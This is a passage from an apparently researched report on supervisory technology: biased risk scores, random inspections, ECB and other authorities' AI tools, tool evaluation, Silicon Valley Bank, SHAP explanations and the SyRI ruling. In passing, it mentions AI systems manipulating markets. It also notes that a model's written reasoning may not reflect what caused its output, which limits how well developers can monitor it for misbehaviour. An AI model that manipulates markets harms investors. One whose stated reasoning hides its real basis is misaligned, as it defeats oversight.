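| Breaches found, as a share of all firms | 5% | 1% |
| Breaches found, as a share of visited firms | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on the breaches that inspectors found, with every unvisited firm labeled as having no breaches, will rate group A five times as risky as group B even though the two groups are identical.

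Later inspections will then seem to confirm the model's mistake. If the authority divides next year's 300 visits in proportion to the scores, it will again send inspectors to 250 firms in group A and 50 in group B, and they will again find about 25 breaches in group A and 5 in group B. If the authority instead visits the 300 firms with the highest scores, they may all be in group A. In that case, inspectors will find about 30 breaches there and record none of the 50 in group B.

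An easy repair is to train the model only on firms that inspectors visited, but this works only if inspectors chose firms within each group more or less at random. They did so in the example, so both groups have a breach rate of 10 per cent among visited firms, as the last row of the table shows. If they had instead chosen their 50 visits to group B by following up complaints, and had found 20 breaches, group B's rate would be 40 per cent and a model would rate it four times as risky as group A.

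The problem is milder for the loan tools. When a borrower stops paying, that reveals a bad grade even if no inspector opened the file, so the authority eventually gets an outcome for nearly every loan. The problem may be worse for suspicious transaction reports. A bank that files many of them may have more criminal customers than its rivals or be better at noticing them, so a bank could be penalized for its diligence if its score is based on the number of reports.

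### Random inspections and their cost

The authority can correct its records if it knows how likely each firm was to get a visit. In the original example, a firm in group A had a one-in-two chance, so each breach found there counts as two. A firm in group B had a one-in-ten chance, so each breach counts as ten. This gives the correct totals of 25 × 2 = 50 breaches in group A and 5 × 10 = 50 in group B. But the method fails if some firms had no chance of a visit, which is true of most firms when an authority visits only those with the highest scores.

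Random inspections fix this. The authority chooses the firms for some of its visits by lottery, whatever their scores. Suppose that visits chosen by score find a breach 20 per cent of the time and random visits 10 per cent of the time. An authority that chooses all 300 of its yearly visits by score will find 60 breaches. If it chooses 30 of them at random instead, it will find 57, of which 54 come from the scored visits and 3 from the random ones. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the authority would give up its least promising visits. About 27 of the random visits each year will also be to firms that have done nothing wrong, and those firms will have to spend time answering questions.

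The authority learns very little from one year of this, since it makes only about 15 random visits to each group and finds one or two breaches in each. After five years, it will have found about 15 breaches in 150 random visits. Group B would account for only two or three of them if group A really were five times as risky, but for seven or eight if the groups were equally risky. So a small number of random visits each year can reveal a very large error within a few years.

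Precise estimates require far more visits. To measure each group's breach rate to within three percentage points in a single year, the authority would need about 217 random visits to each group, for a total well over its budget of 300 visits.

Random sampling is easier with larger populations, because a sample's precision depends mostly on its own size and very little on the number of firms it comes from. The UK's FCA expects to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses between late 2028 and 2030, if Parliament passes the necessary law, EconoTimes reports. Several bodies supervise these businesses now, and the records they hand over will partly reflect how hard each one looked for breaches. If the overall breach rate were about 10 per cent, 600 random inspections would measure it to within about 2.4 percentage points, and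 the FCA could check its risk scores against that figure from the start.

### The European Central Bank's tools

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's banks together with national authorities, and has one of the largest collections of supervisory tools. Elizabeth McCaul, then on the ECB's Supervisory Board, said it had developed 14 applications and platforms in three years for more than 3,500 users, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. The table draws on her remarks, ECB slides and a summary by the consultancy iason.

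| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| Athena | Searches, translates and analyses supervisory documents |
| Heimdall | Reads applications for approval of bank directors and executives |
| Medusa | Checks the consistency of reports on banks' internal risk models |
| Agora | Holds banks' supervisory data in a single store |
| GABI | Builds and compares large numbers of statistical models |
| Navi | Draws networks, such as complicated ownership structures |
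| Delphi | Looks for early signs of risk in market and social media data |

Most of these tools help supervisors find or compare information, and people still do the scoring. Supervisors in many countries also share the same store of documents and data, which is an unusual advantage. A supervisor who finds a weakness in one bank's risk model can look for the same weakness in reports on banks in other countries.

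Agora shows why the ECB became interested in language models. Supervisors originally needed to know some programming to get data out of it. A language model can turn a question in ordinary English into a database query, so those who can't program can get the data too. But this also introduces a new kind of mistake, because someone who asks for "property loans" may get a correct total for mortgages and never notice that the query left out loans to developers.

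In February 2026 the ECB launched the first version of a single entry point to its applications, dashboards and AI assistants, according to *High expectation but low integration?* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026), a study for the Financial Stability Institute. The programme for the ECB's *Supervision innovators conference* (2026) that September listed separate sessions on Athena as an AI companion and on Athena assistants built for particular supervisory tasks.

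### Generative AI inside supervisory authorities

Prototypes are quick to make. At an event in June 2024, more than 50 people from 15 institutions spent three and a half days working on four uses of language models in supervision. *Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results, including an assistant from the Philippine central bank that answers supervisors' questions and is meant to check banks' documents against the rules.

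Regular use came more slowly. The Financial Stability Institute surveyed 42 authorities between January and March 2025. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports that 32 of them were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. Most of those 12 let supervisors decide whether to use the tools, and only one had a tool that supervisors needed to complete a process.

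Surveys differ on how much AI use has grown since. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three quarters of 35 authorities used AI, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. Chiu and Prenio surveyed 43 authorities between February and April 2026, and their percentages imply that about 15 were using generative AI for supervision. That is only slightly more than in 2025, even though they surveyed a network of authorities that are especially active in this field. Central Banking counts any form of AI and its respondents change slightly each year, which may explain part of the gap. AI use has almost certainly grown, but it seems unlikely to have tripled in one year.

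The tools in regular use in early 2025 mostly did basic work with documents. Supervisors used them to draft and edit inspection reports and letters, and to summarise or translate news articles and firms' submissions. Many used publicly available products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Summarising was still the most common use in Central Banking's 2026 survey.

### Retrieval and document review

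Several authorities are building chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about the authorities' own rules. The software splits the rules and guidance into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a supervisor asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. It then gives those passages to a language model and tells the model to answer from them and cite them.

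Drawing on verified sources in this way can make answers more accurate, as BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) notes. It also lets a supervisor open the cited rule. Prenio's suggestion that citations eliminate the black-box problem seems too strong, because a citation identifies a passage the model received, but the model may have misinterpreted that passage or never received another one that mattered.

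For example, international standards generally limit a bank's exposure to a single borrower to 25 per cent of its core capital. When one of the world's systemically important banks lends to another, the limit is 15 per cent. If the search returns the general rule but misses the exception, the chatbot will give the wrong limit with a genuine citation. One authority in Prenio's stocktake is testing a version that adds a map of how rules relate to each other, and is comparing the computing costs. The map might catch such cases.

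Other tools review what firms submit. One authority receives long annual compliance reports on many payment companies, in formats from scanned pages to slides. Its application extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades how well each company complies. Supervisors use the results to choose companies to examine and to identify cases for enforcement. The language model's grades are therefore very close to risk scores, and they are based on reports written by the companies' own external auditors.

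Language models can also do some jobs that older software failed at. Prenio's 2024 study describes a tool for analysing board minutes. Its developers trained it on two and a half years of minutes from a few institutions, but they struggled to define useful keywords in a language where the same word can have several meanings, and the tool missed the main ideas. By 2025 another authority was developing a language-model version to map the topics discussed, the range of opinion and how far each director dominated the meeting. Supervisors would still need to remember that minutes are an edited account of a meeting.

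Additional Tier 1 bonds are supposed to absorb losses when a bank is in serious trouble. BIS's *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026) describes a procedure that compares the prospectuses for these bonds with capital rules and ranks the differences for a supervisor to consider. In a test on documents from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank, whose bondholders went to court after losing their money, the procedure found differences that had mattered in those disputes.

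The researchers anonymised the documents, presumably because a language model may have read about the disputes during training. The result is encouraging because it concerns a specific legal problem that had real consequences. But both banks were already known to have had disputes, so the test was easier than screening hundreds of prospectuses without knowing which differences will matter.

### Errors and omissions

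In the 2025 stocktake, authorities most often named user acceptance and inaccurate information as challenges in making generative AI part of their work. Some nevertheless expected the technology to give them more accurate information. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about errors while a tool is only an optional reference. The stocktake doesn't measure how inaccurate the tools are.

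Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. The BIS expects these "hallucinations" to become rarer but doubts that developers can eliminate them, and concludes that people need to oversee the models, especially in tasks that involve logical reasoning. In a summary with citations, such errors are manageable, because a supervisor who reads that a bank has no plan for a cyberattack can open the cited page and check.

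Omissions are harder to catch than false alarms. Suppose 300 compliance reports contain 1,200 problems and a tool finds 95 per cent of them. If supervisors check everything it flags, they will remove its false alarms but never see the 60 problems it missed. To estimate how many problems the tool misses, they have to read a random sample of reports in full. In 30 reports they would expect to find about six missed problems, enough to show roughly how often the tool fails. This is the same remedy as random inspections, but it takes much less work because the authority already has the documents.

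### From assistants to agents

The BIS expects authorities to start with copilots, which are assistants that help staff, and to move later to agents that carry out narrow tasks on their own. Much of the work on copilots is still experimental. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project AISE*, for instance, uses only synthetic data to explore AI for supervisory analysis. Hong Kong's central bank is adding generative AI to its supervision platform to help staff compile the written evidence for rating banks' capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity.

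Chiu and Prenio report that at least one authority already uses an agent to handle firms' applications for regulatory permission. The agent checks whether an application is complete, retrieves data about the firm, and either returns the application, sends it to a supervisor or approves it. Few authorities could do the same soon, because an agent needs connected systems and only eight of the 43 authorities in the survey had fully connected theirs.

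The FCA's October 2026 proposal for agents that help with casework is more cautious. The agents would bring together a firm's returns and the FCA's intelligence about it. Specialists would still judge whether AI systems had manipulated a market or whether something threatened the wider financial system. Rathi's draft speech included no timetable.

This division of labour is sensible, but assembling a file also takes judgement. If the agent leaves out a warning the firm received two years ago as irrelevant, the firm will seem to the specialist to have a clean record.

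## What it means for a supervisory tool to work

People who discuss suptech mean at least four different things when they say a tool works. An AI agent that leaves old warnings out of firms' files, for example, could work in the sense of saving supervisors hours and still make supervision worse.

### Four meanings of success

A tool that checks how a lender has graded its loans can work in several senses. In the weakest sense, it works if the data load and the model produces scores. It can also work in the sense that supervisors use it, which the authority can measure by counting log-ins, or that it saves time, for instance by cutting a review from five days to two. In the most demanding sense, it works if it improves supervision, so that supervisors find bad loans they would otherwise have missed and the lender sets money aside before the losses arrive.

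A tool can run, be widely used and save time without improving supervision. Supervisors may open it every morning because their managers told them to. They may finish reviews faster because they have stopped reading the files that the tool scores as safe. A tool that one specialist runs once a year can still be valuable if it helps uncover a fraud.

Improvement is also the hardest to measure, because nobody sees what supervisors would have found, or what the lender would have done, without the tool.

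### What authorities count

Prenio's 2024 study for the Financial Stability Institute provides the best evidence on how authorities judge their own tools. It draws on survey replies from 32 members of a network of authorities especially active in suptech, and on interviews with eight authorities about particular tools.

Of the 32 authorities, 23 (72 per cent) said they assess whether a tool has been introduced successfully. Nearly all of these look at how much people use it. About half look at whether the intended users know about it, and more than a third look at how much time it saves. Only a small minority count the problems the tool has helped supervisors find.

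The study also reports that 72 per cent of authorities had at least one successfully deployed tool. These are the same 23 authorities that assessed their tools, so every authority that made an assessment found a success. The study counts the other nine, which made no assessment, as having none. The figure therefore partly measures how many authorities assess their tools.

Fewer authorities, 53 per cent (17 of the 32), had a critical tool, which almost all respondents defined as one that has become indispensable to all or part of a supervisory process. This standard is stricter than use because it excludes tools that people are only trying out, but an authority can still depend on a bad tool. A risk rating used to decide where inspectors go becomes indispensable once the authority stops making that decision any other way, whether or not the rating ranks firms correctly.

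In the survey, fewer than half of the 23 authorities with a successful tool had one for assessing financial risk, compared with almost two thirds of the 17 with a critical tool. Prenio infers that such tools are hard to get right but matter a lot when they succeed. The counts fit that reading. They come to at most 11 authorities in the first group and about 11 in the second, so it looks as if nearly every authority that used a risk-assessment tool successfully came to depend on it.

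Prenio concludes that suptech has so far made existing supervision more efficient but has not produced new approaches. Efficiency can improve supervision by giving supervisors more time for work that needs judgement. The survey had no question about whether they spent the time that way.

### Why supervisors kept some tools and ignored others

Most of the tools that lasted speed up a step supervisors already had to take, such as checking loan grades or screening candidates for bank boards. Another of these tools charts new mortgages by interest rate, purpose and size relative to the property's value. It uses a credit database that supervisors had held for years, and lets them compare banks and spot errors in their reports.

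The interviewees also named tools that had not caught on.

| Tool | Why few supervisors relied on it |
|---|---|
| Analyser of board minutes | It missed the main ideas, and supervisors had to ask a separate data unit to run it |
| Risk annotation of firms' documents | Staff had to adapt it to each new topic, and again only the data unit could run it |
| Social media monitor | Some platforms blocked the automated copying of posts, and supervisors had never worked from posts before |
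| Data lake (one store for all supervisory data) | Users had to write queries in SQL, a database language |
| Automatic drafting of working papers and letters | Supervisors lacked confidence in it |

Lack of interest doesn't explain all of these cases. Demand for the data lake exceeded expectations, but only the few people who knew SQL could use it. Supervisors hesitated to use the drafting tool even though it automated a routine step in their existing work. Prenio adds that supervisors may resist tools that look for risks because the results can seem to cast doubt on their competence. The resulting advice is to tell supervisors plainly what a tool is for and what it will miss.

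The authorities chose these examples themselves, so the list gives plausible reasons for failure without showing how common each one is. The reasons also explain only why supervisors use or ignore a tool. Supervisors might ignore a useful tool or rely on one that misleads them.

Language models have since removed some of the obstacles, such as the need for SQL. They have also made it easy to build tools without fitting them into supervisors' work. In November 2026, supervisors were still saying that authorities must embed their AI "toys" properly, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026).

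### Strategies, dedicated units and cloud computing

Prenio found that authorities with a written suptech strategy, about two thirds of the 32, were more likely to report both successful and critical tools. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that Prenio co-wrote, complicates this finding. The BIS working paper analysed answers from 112 authorities in 97 countries to the Cambridge SupTech Lab's 2024 survey, which asked how far each authority had got with 104 possible uses of suptech. The average authority had about seven live tools, one had 45, and many had none.

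Because of all the zeros, the researchers used a hurdle model, which splits the question in two:

expected number of tools = (chance of having any) × (average number among authorities that have some)

If 60 per cent of authorities of a certain kind have a live tool, and those authorities have ten on average, the expected number of live tools for an authority of that kind is six. The first part of the model uses features such as an authority's size, type and region, and the second part adds its organisation and strategies.

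Authorities with a dedicated suptech unit had about 6.5 more live tools than those without one, other things being equal. The researchers also looked at strategies for suptech, data governance and digital transformation. Having just one of these strategies was associated with eight or nine fewer live tools, while having all three was associated with about 24 more (the paper's summary says 20). A suptech strategy alone was, however, associated with about seven more early trials, and the researchers suggest that such strategies concentrate on experiments at the expense of putting tools into use.

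The figure of 24 is the estimate for the combination of all three strategies, on top of separate estimates for each strategy and each pair. Estimates from this kind of model don't simply add up, so the true gap in tools between an authority with all three strategies and one with none is unclear. Adding them would give a gap of 47, but no authority in the sample had more than 45 tools. Only 29 authorities had a suptech strategy, so at most 29 had all three.

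The results on AI rest on even fewer cases. Authorities that used a public cloud (computing power rented from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft) were 47 percentage points more likely to be at least exploring AI tools than authorities with no cloud. Only 45 authorities answered that question, and five of them used a public cloud. Among 36 authorities, those that relied entirely on outside suppliers were 62 percentage points less likely to be doing anything with AI than those that built their own tools.

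None of this shows that creating a unit or writing three strategies will produce tools. An authority that already runs 20 tools has a good reason to set up a unit to manage them, and an ambitious chief executive might introduce the unit, the strategies and the tools together. The study also measures success in the weakest sense, by counting live tools, so an authority with 30 neglected dashboards would score higher than one with a single tool that catches bad loans.

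### Effects on lenders in Brazil

There is very little evidence on whether suptech changes what banks do. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (2025), Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik describe suptech's effectiveness in disciplining risky banks as "largely unexamined" and call their study the first empirical analysis of it. They use confidential records from the Central Bank of Brazil, where Van Doornik works.

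Since the end of 2010, the central bank has run an early-warning system that compares each lender with its own past and with similar lenders, and checks whether its reports are consistent. A sharp fall in a lender's capital can trigger an alert even if capital stays above the legal minimum. Analysts pass the alert to the supervisors responsible for that lender, who respond with anything from an email to a visit. Between 2010 and 2022, supervisors contacted 204 of the 1,285 lenders in the study at least once. Half of the issues took no more than 25 days to resolve.

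The researchers measured how much a lender's accounts changed in the two years after supervisors contacted it, then subtracted the change at lenders that had not been contacted. Contacted lenders reported about 20 per cent more problem loans and set aside more money for losses. They also lowered their credit ratings of their riskiest borrowers, which brought those ratings closer to other lenders' ratings of the same borrowers. This suggests that the lenders had been understating bad loans they already held. The lenders then cut credit by about 5 per cent to borrowers who were behind on payments, relative to sounder borrowers.

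These are changes in behaviour, so the study comes much closer to measuring better supervision than a count of log-ins does. But the central bank didn't choose the 204 lenders it contacted at random. They were larger on average than the other lenders, with thinner capital and lower profits. The researchers dealt with this reasonably well, for example by checking that the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand and by matching contacted lenders with similar ones that weren't contacted.

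A larger problem is that the study measures the effect of hearing from a supervisor after an alert. Few of the alerts concerned loans, and the researchers think lenders became more careful because they realised how much the central bank could see. If so, emailing lenders chosen at random might have worked almost as well. Supervisors without the system might also have contacted many of the same lenders. The study is good evidence that light supervisory pressure works, but weaker evidence that the software directed it at the right lenders.

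### Silicon Valley Bank

The alerts that the researchers studied in Brazil led to action. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States knew about many of its weaknesses well before it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly because technology companies made deposits that exceeded the insured limit. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

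The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. A finding is a formal notice that a bank must fix something. The Federal Reserve's list includes six findings from 2 November 2021 about how the bank managed its ability to meet withdrawals, covering areas such as its stress tests and emergency funding plan. All six were still open 16 months later.

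Supervisors nevertheless kept rating the bank's liquidity as satisfactory. In late 2021 staff wondered whether they could reasonably lower a rating given only that July, and they made their first downgrade in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank's board to deal with its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence than before. In 2021 they had dropped another planned agreement, on information technology, because they didn't expect policymakers to pursue it.

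A tool that produced a finding in thirty seconds would probably have changed very little because, as Prenio notes, technology can't supply the willingness to act. Better tools might even have prolonged the delay. When supervisors feel they never have quite enough evidence, software that makes evidence easy to collect could lead their superiors to expect more.

The review also found that supervisors underestimated how vulnerable the bank was. They didn't see interest rates as a material risk to it until late 2022, although it had been breaching its own long-term limits for that risk on and off since 2017. Good analysis could have helped if it used the right measure. A standard indicator, the ratio of core deposits to total assets, made the bank's funding look stable because it counted large uninsured deposits as core. A model built on that indicator would also have underestimated the bank's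 vulnerability.

Social media helped fuel the run, and social media monitoring is one of the tools that supervisors in Prenio's study found little use for. Monitoring might have given the authorities a few hours' notice, but by then it was too late to repair the bank.

Earlier bank failures followed a similar pattern to Silicon Valley Bank's. The same Federal Reserve review cites a 2011 study in which the Fed's inspector general examined 35 failures of smaller banks and concluded that many examiners had identified the key risks but hadn't acted firmly enough in time. Reviews of failed banks leave out banks that fixed their problems after supervisors found them, so they can't show how often supervisors act too late. But they do show that an authority judging its tools should consider how long firms take to fix problems as well as how many problems the tools find.

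### Tests that would show an effect

The most convincing test of a tool is to assign cases at random to be reviewed with or without it. Suppose an authority reviews 400 small lenders a year. Supervisors use the new tool for 200 of them, chosen at random, and work as before on the rest. If they confirm serious problems at 40 lenders without the tool and 60 with it, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The tool almost certainly helped. With only 50 lenders in each group, the same rates would give a margin of 17 points, too wide to show whether the tool helped. An authority that oversees a few dozen large banks would have to randomise something more numerous, such as documents or alerts.

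To test whether the Brazilian system picks the right lenders, the central bank could send the same number of emails to lenders the software chose and to lenders supervisors chose without it, then compare what the lenders corrected. The two groups would need to be geographically far apart, because Degryse and colleagues found that lenders in the same municipality as a contacted lender also began to report more honestly. This spillover would make the tool look less useful than it is.

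A narrower test uses planted cases to measure how much supervisors miss. For example, the authority could add 40 altered files, each with a known problem, to a batch of 400 without telling the supervisors which they are. If supervisors using the tool catch 34, they are finding about 85 per cent of problems of that kind. Some of the planted files should be ones the tool is known to get wrong, to see whether supervisors correct it. The method is cheap, but it covers only the problems that somebody thought to plant.

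In a blind comparison, experienced supervisors grade the same files as the tool without seeing its output. At least two supervisors should grade each file, because people disagree. If two supervisors give the same grade 80 per cent of the time and the tool matches each of them 78 per cent of the time, the tool is about as consistent with them as another supervisor would be. But the tool and the supervisors may make the same mistakes. A model and a supervisor that both relied on the standard deposit ratio would both have rated Silicon Valley Bank as safe.

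No financial authority appears to have published a test of any of these kinds for a tool that its supervisors use. The closest are experiments with prototypes, such as the BIS's money-laundering simulation, which left out the supervisors who would act on the results. Published results from pilots are often less informative. The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Amazon Web Services (2025), a non-profit and a cloud company, report that a document tool that Amazon helped to build and Australian authorities tested reached as much as 93 per cent "confidence" in some outputs. They also report that a Portuguese pilot checked up to 20 per cent of compliance rules automatically. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer and an automatic check can give the wrong result.

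Authorities ask more of the firms they supervise. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of advanced AI. The framework includes testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Authorities may well do similar work on their own tools in private, but outsiders can't learn from it.

Degryse and colleagues cite research that measured the effect of bank inspections in Italy by using the nearly random way inspectors chose the banks. An authority can test a new tool similarly by assigning it by lottery, which is easiest while the tool is being introduced. If ten teams will receive the tool over the course of a year, the authority can draw lots for the order and compare the early teams with those still waiting. Ten teams are too few for a precise answer, but the lottery costs almost nothing, and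 the comparison is no longer possible once every team has the tool.

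## Explaining a tool's output to supervisors, firms and courts

A lottery can show that a tool helps supervisors, but not why it picked any particular firm. Suppose a model gives a small lender a high risk score, inspectors visit, and the authority orders the lender to raise its capital. The inspectors, the lender and perhaps a judge will want different explanations.

### Four meanings of explanation

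An explanation can show the steps by which the model gets from the inputs to the score. It can also list the inputs that affected one particular score. A supervisor might learn that rapid growth accounts for most of a lender's score without being able to follow the calculation. Lawyers usually use the word to mean the facts and rules that justify a decision. An auditor may only want to reproduce the result by running the same model on the same data.

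An authority can have one of these without the others. It might publish its whole formula but have no good reason for the capital order, or it might reproduce a score exactly without anyone understanding it.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer checking the tool | How does the model compute scores? | Code, training data and documentation |
| Supervisor responsible for the lender | What raised this lender's score? | The inputs that mattered most |
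| Lender facing the order | What did we do wrong, and under which rule? | Legal reasons and the evidence for them |
| Court or auditor, years later | Are those reasons sound, and did the tool really produce this score? | The legal reasons, and records that allow a rerun |

The terms "interpretable" and "explainable" don't have agreed meanings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper on the models that financial firms use, calls a model interpretable if people can understand its inner workings, and explainable if people can say why it produced an output. It notes that the US standards body NIST uses the two words the other way round. According to a 2024 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, "explainable" has no proper operational definition.

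Authorities can lose the ability to reproduce a result without noticing, because lenders correct their old returns and engineers retrain models. To rerun a 2026 score in 2029, an authority must have kept the data as they stood when it produced the score, the model version and the cut-off. For a language model, it also needs the exact instructions and any passages the software retrieved. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, that nobody can critically assess AI results they can't understand, explain or reproduce.

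### Shapley values

SHAP is a method for finding out which inputs moved a score. It is based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members that comes from game theory. A British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite found that SHAP was among the explanation techniques financial firms used most.

Suppose a firm's risk score is 10 with neither of two factors, 30 with factor A alone, 20 with factor B alone and 60 with both. A factor's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds to the score across the possible orders of adding the factors. A adds 20 points if it is added first, raising the score from 10 to 30, and 40 points if it is added after B, raising the score from 20 to 60, so its Shapley value is 30. B adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 20. Together, the two values account for the whole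 50-point rise from 10 to 60.

For any number of factors n, the credit for factor i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of factors that leaves out i, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S arrive before i. With two factors it is always one half:

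A = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

B = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20

The credits always add up in this way. In the formula from slides by Joseph (2019), a Bank of England economist, the prediction equals a base value plus the contribution of each input, which here is 10 + 30 + 20 = 60.

Twenty factors can form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software replaces an "absent" factor with data from other firms, and the choice of firms affects the result. A young lender's growth may get a large value when the lender is compared with all lenders, but a value close to zero when it is compared with other young ones.

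Shapley values describe the model, and they can be correct when the model is wrong. If inspectors' past habits have biased the scores, the Shapley values will accurately divide a biased score among the model's inputs. They also don't show what causes breaches. Suppose filing returns late worsens a lender's score. Late returns and serious breaches may both result from a badly run back office, in which case a lender that starts filing on time will get a better score without becoming any safer.

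The credits don't even show the firm how much its score would improve if it dealt with factor A. The score would fall from 60 to 20, a drop of 40, although A's credit is only 30. Dealing with A would remove all 20 of the points that appear only when both factors are present, but the method splits those points equally and credits A with half.

An explanation can also cite only the information the model was given. In *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, Suss and Treitel (2019) built an early-warning model for the Bank of England's supervisors from banks' confidential returns. In a later post, Suss and Treitel (2020) describe using Shapley values to test which inputs significantly affected its predictions. They also say the model had no direct data on the quality of a bank's management or its culture. If bad management was the real trouble at a bank, the explanation would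 have had to cite other factors.

Even an authority that gives its staff explanations may give them the wrong kind. According to Engstrom and Ho's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), the SEC's tool for investment advisers sends enforcement staff the names of high-risk advisers and the weight of each feature in the score. They say the weights come from Gini importance, a measure of how much each feature helps the model sort its training cases. In its standard form, this measure gives one ranking for the whole model. If the SEC used the standard form, staff would have received the same weights for an adviser with suspicious fees as for one with a suspicious disciplinary record. Engstrom and Ho hope that staff will demand intelligible outputs and that this will serve as a kind of internal due process. That seems plausible, but only if the explanation is about the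 adviser in question.

### Unstable explanations and the case for simple models

SHAP and LIME both explain a model that has already been built. LIME changes a firm's data slightly many times, records how the score responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect research on how such methods can fail. A small change in the data can produce a drastically different explanation. An explanation can also look plausible while misrepresenting what the model did, and there is no agreed way to measure whether it is correct.

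Explanations of a model's scores are often unstable when its inputs move together. Lenders that expand their lending quickly usually hire quickly too, so a model can get much the same information from either figure. After retraining on one more month of data, it may rely on hiring instead of lending and still give a lender the same score. A supervisor who told the lender in March that its loan growth was the concern would have to say in April that it was the hiring. The authority can guard against this by repeating the explanation on several retrained versions of the model and relying only on inputs that matter in all of them.

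The alternative is a model simple enough to explain without a second method. In the logistic formula for small lenders given earlier, rapid growth adds 1.2 to the total and two late returns add another 1.2, so anyone can check on paper that they contributed equally. A model with readable rules can still have too many to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with 200 branches is opaque in practice even though each rule is readable.

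A simpler model may be somewhat less accurate. Suss and Treitel found that a random forest predicted bank distress significantly better than the other models they tried, including linear regression. However, they measured distress by supervisors' own assessments between 2006 and 2012, so their result shows that the forest better predicted what supervisors thought.

An authority can use its own records to measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a simple formula over a complex model. If a random forest would find 62 serious breaches in 300 visits and the simple formula 59, missing three breaches seems acceptable in return for scores that everybody can check. If the simple formula would find only 40, the loss seems too large. An authority can also use the simple model for its official scores and the complex one to check them, as the international body for insurance supervisors suggests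 to insurers. ACPR (2020), the French banking and insurance supervisor, recommends something similar for auditing firms' AI. Its auditors would study the code and data, and also test the model from outside against a rival model and a benchmark dataset of their own.

### A language model's stated reasons

Language models can produce explanations without extra software. Suppose one grades a payment company's compliance report as weak "because the company has no plan for a cyberattack". The model produced that sentence as it produces all its text, by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so the sentence may not describe how the model arrived at the grade. A reason written after the grade can't have caused it, while a reason written before the grade probably influenced it, because each word depends on the words before it. Even then, something the model never mentioned, such as clumsy English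 in the report, may have led to both the reason and the grade. AI developers face the same doubt when they read their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

A supervisor can test the stated reason by adding a cyberattack plan to a copy of the report and running the tool again. Each version needs several runs because a language model picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. If the original report gets "weak" in nine runs out of ten and the altered copy gets it in eight, the missing plan explains very little of the rating.

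The stated reason can still be useful, because a supervisor can check whether the company has a plan. If the plan is missing, that can justify a decision regardless of what caused the model to produce that reason.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court had to rule on a risk model that the government used but refused to explain. The case concerned welfare fraud, but the model worked much like a supervisor's risk score.

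SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, looked for fraud in benefits and taxes and for breaches of labour law. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign, such as two people on benefits who had registered at different addresses but lived together. More improbable signs earned more points.

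If a person's total passed a cut-off, the foundation restored their name, and analysts at a government inspectorate judged whether the case was worth investigating. If they thought so, the minister sent the bodies a risk report and could keep it for up to two years. The government used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts.

In February 2020 The Hague District Court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because it violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, but it found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had withheld the model even from the judges, because it said people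 would adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked. The judges therefore could not check the government's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or tell whether the model was in effect picking out people with low incomes or an immigrant background.

The analysts' review didn't satisfy the court, because nobody outside knew how the analysts made their choices either. The court also objected to the amount of data involved and to the lack of an independent check before each project.

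The court's finding on the risk report matters most for supervisors. The government pointed out that a report didn't always lead to an investigation and could never be the only basis for a penalty. The court held that a report still had a significant effect on the private life of the person it concerned. No law required the authorities to tell people about a report, so it was hard to see how those people could defend themselves.

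One district court's ruling on the privacy of residents doesn't transfer directly to banks, which have a weaker claim to a private life and expect their supervisors to watch them. The court also left room for some secrecy, since it objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate". An authority that let an independent examiner see everything would be in a much stronger position than the Dutch government was.

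### Duties to give reasons

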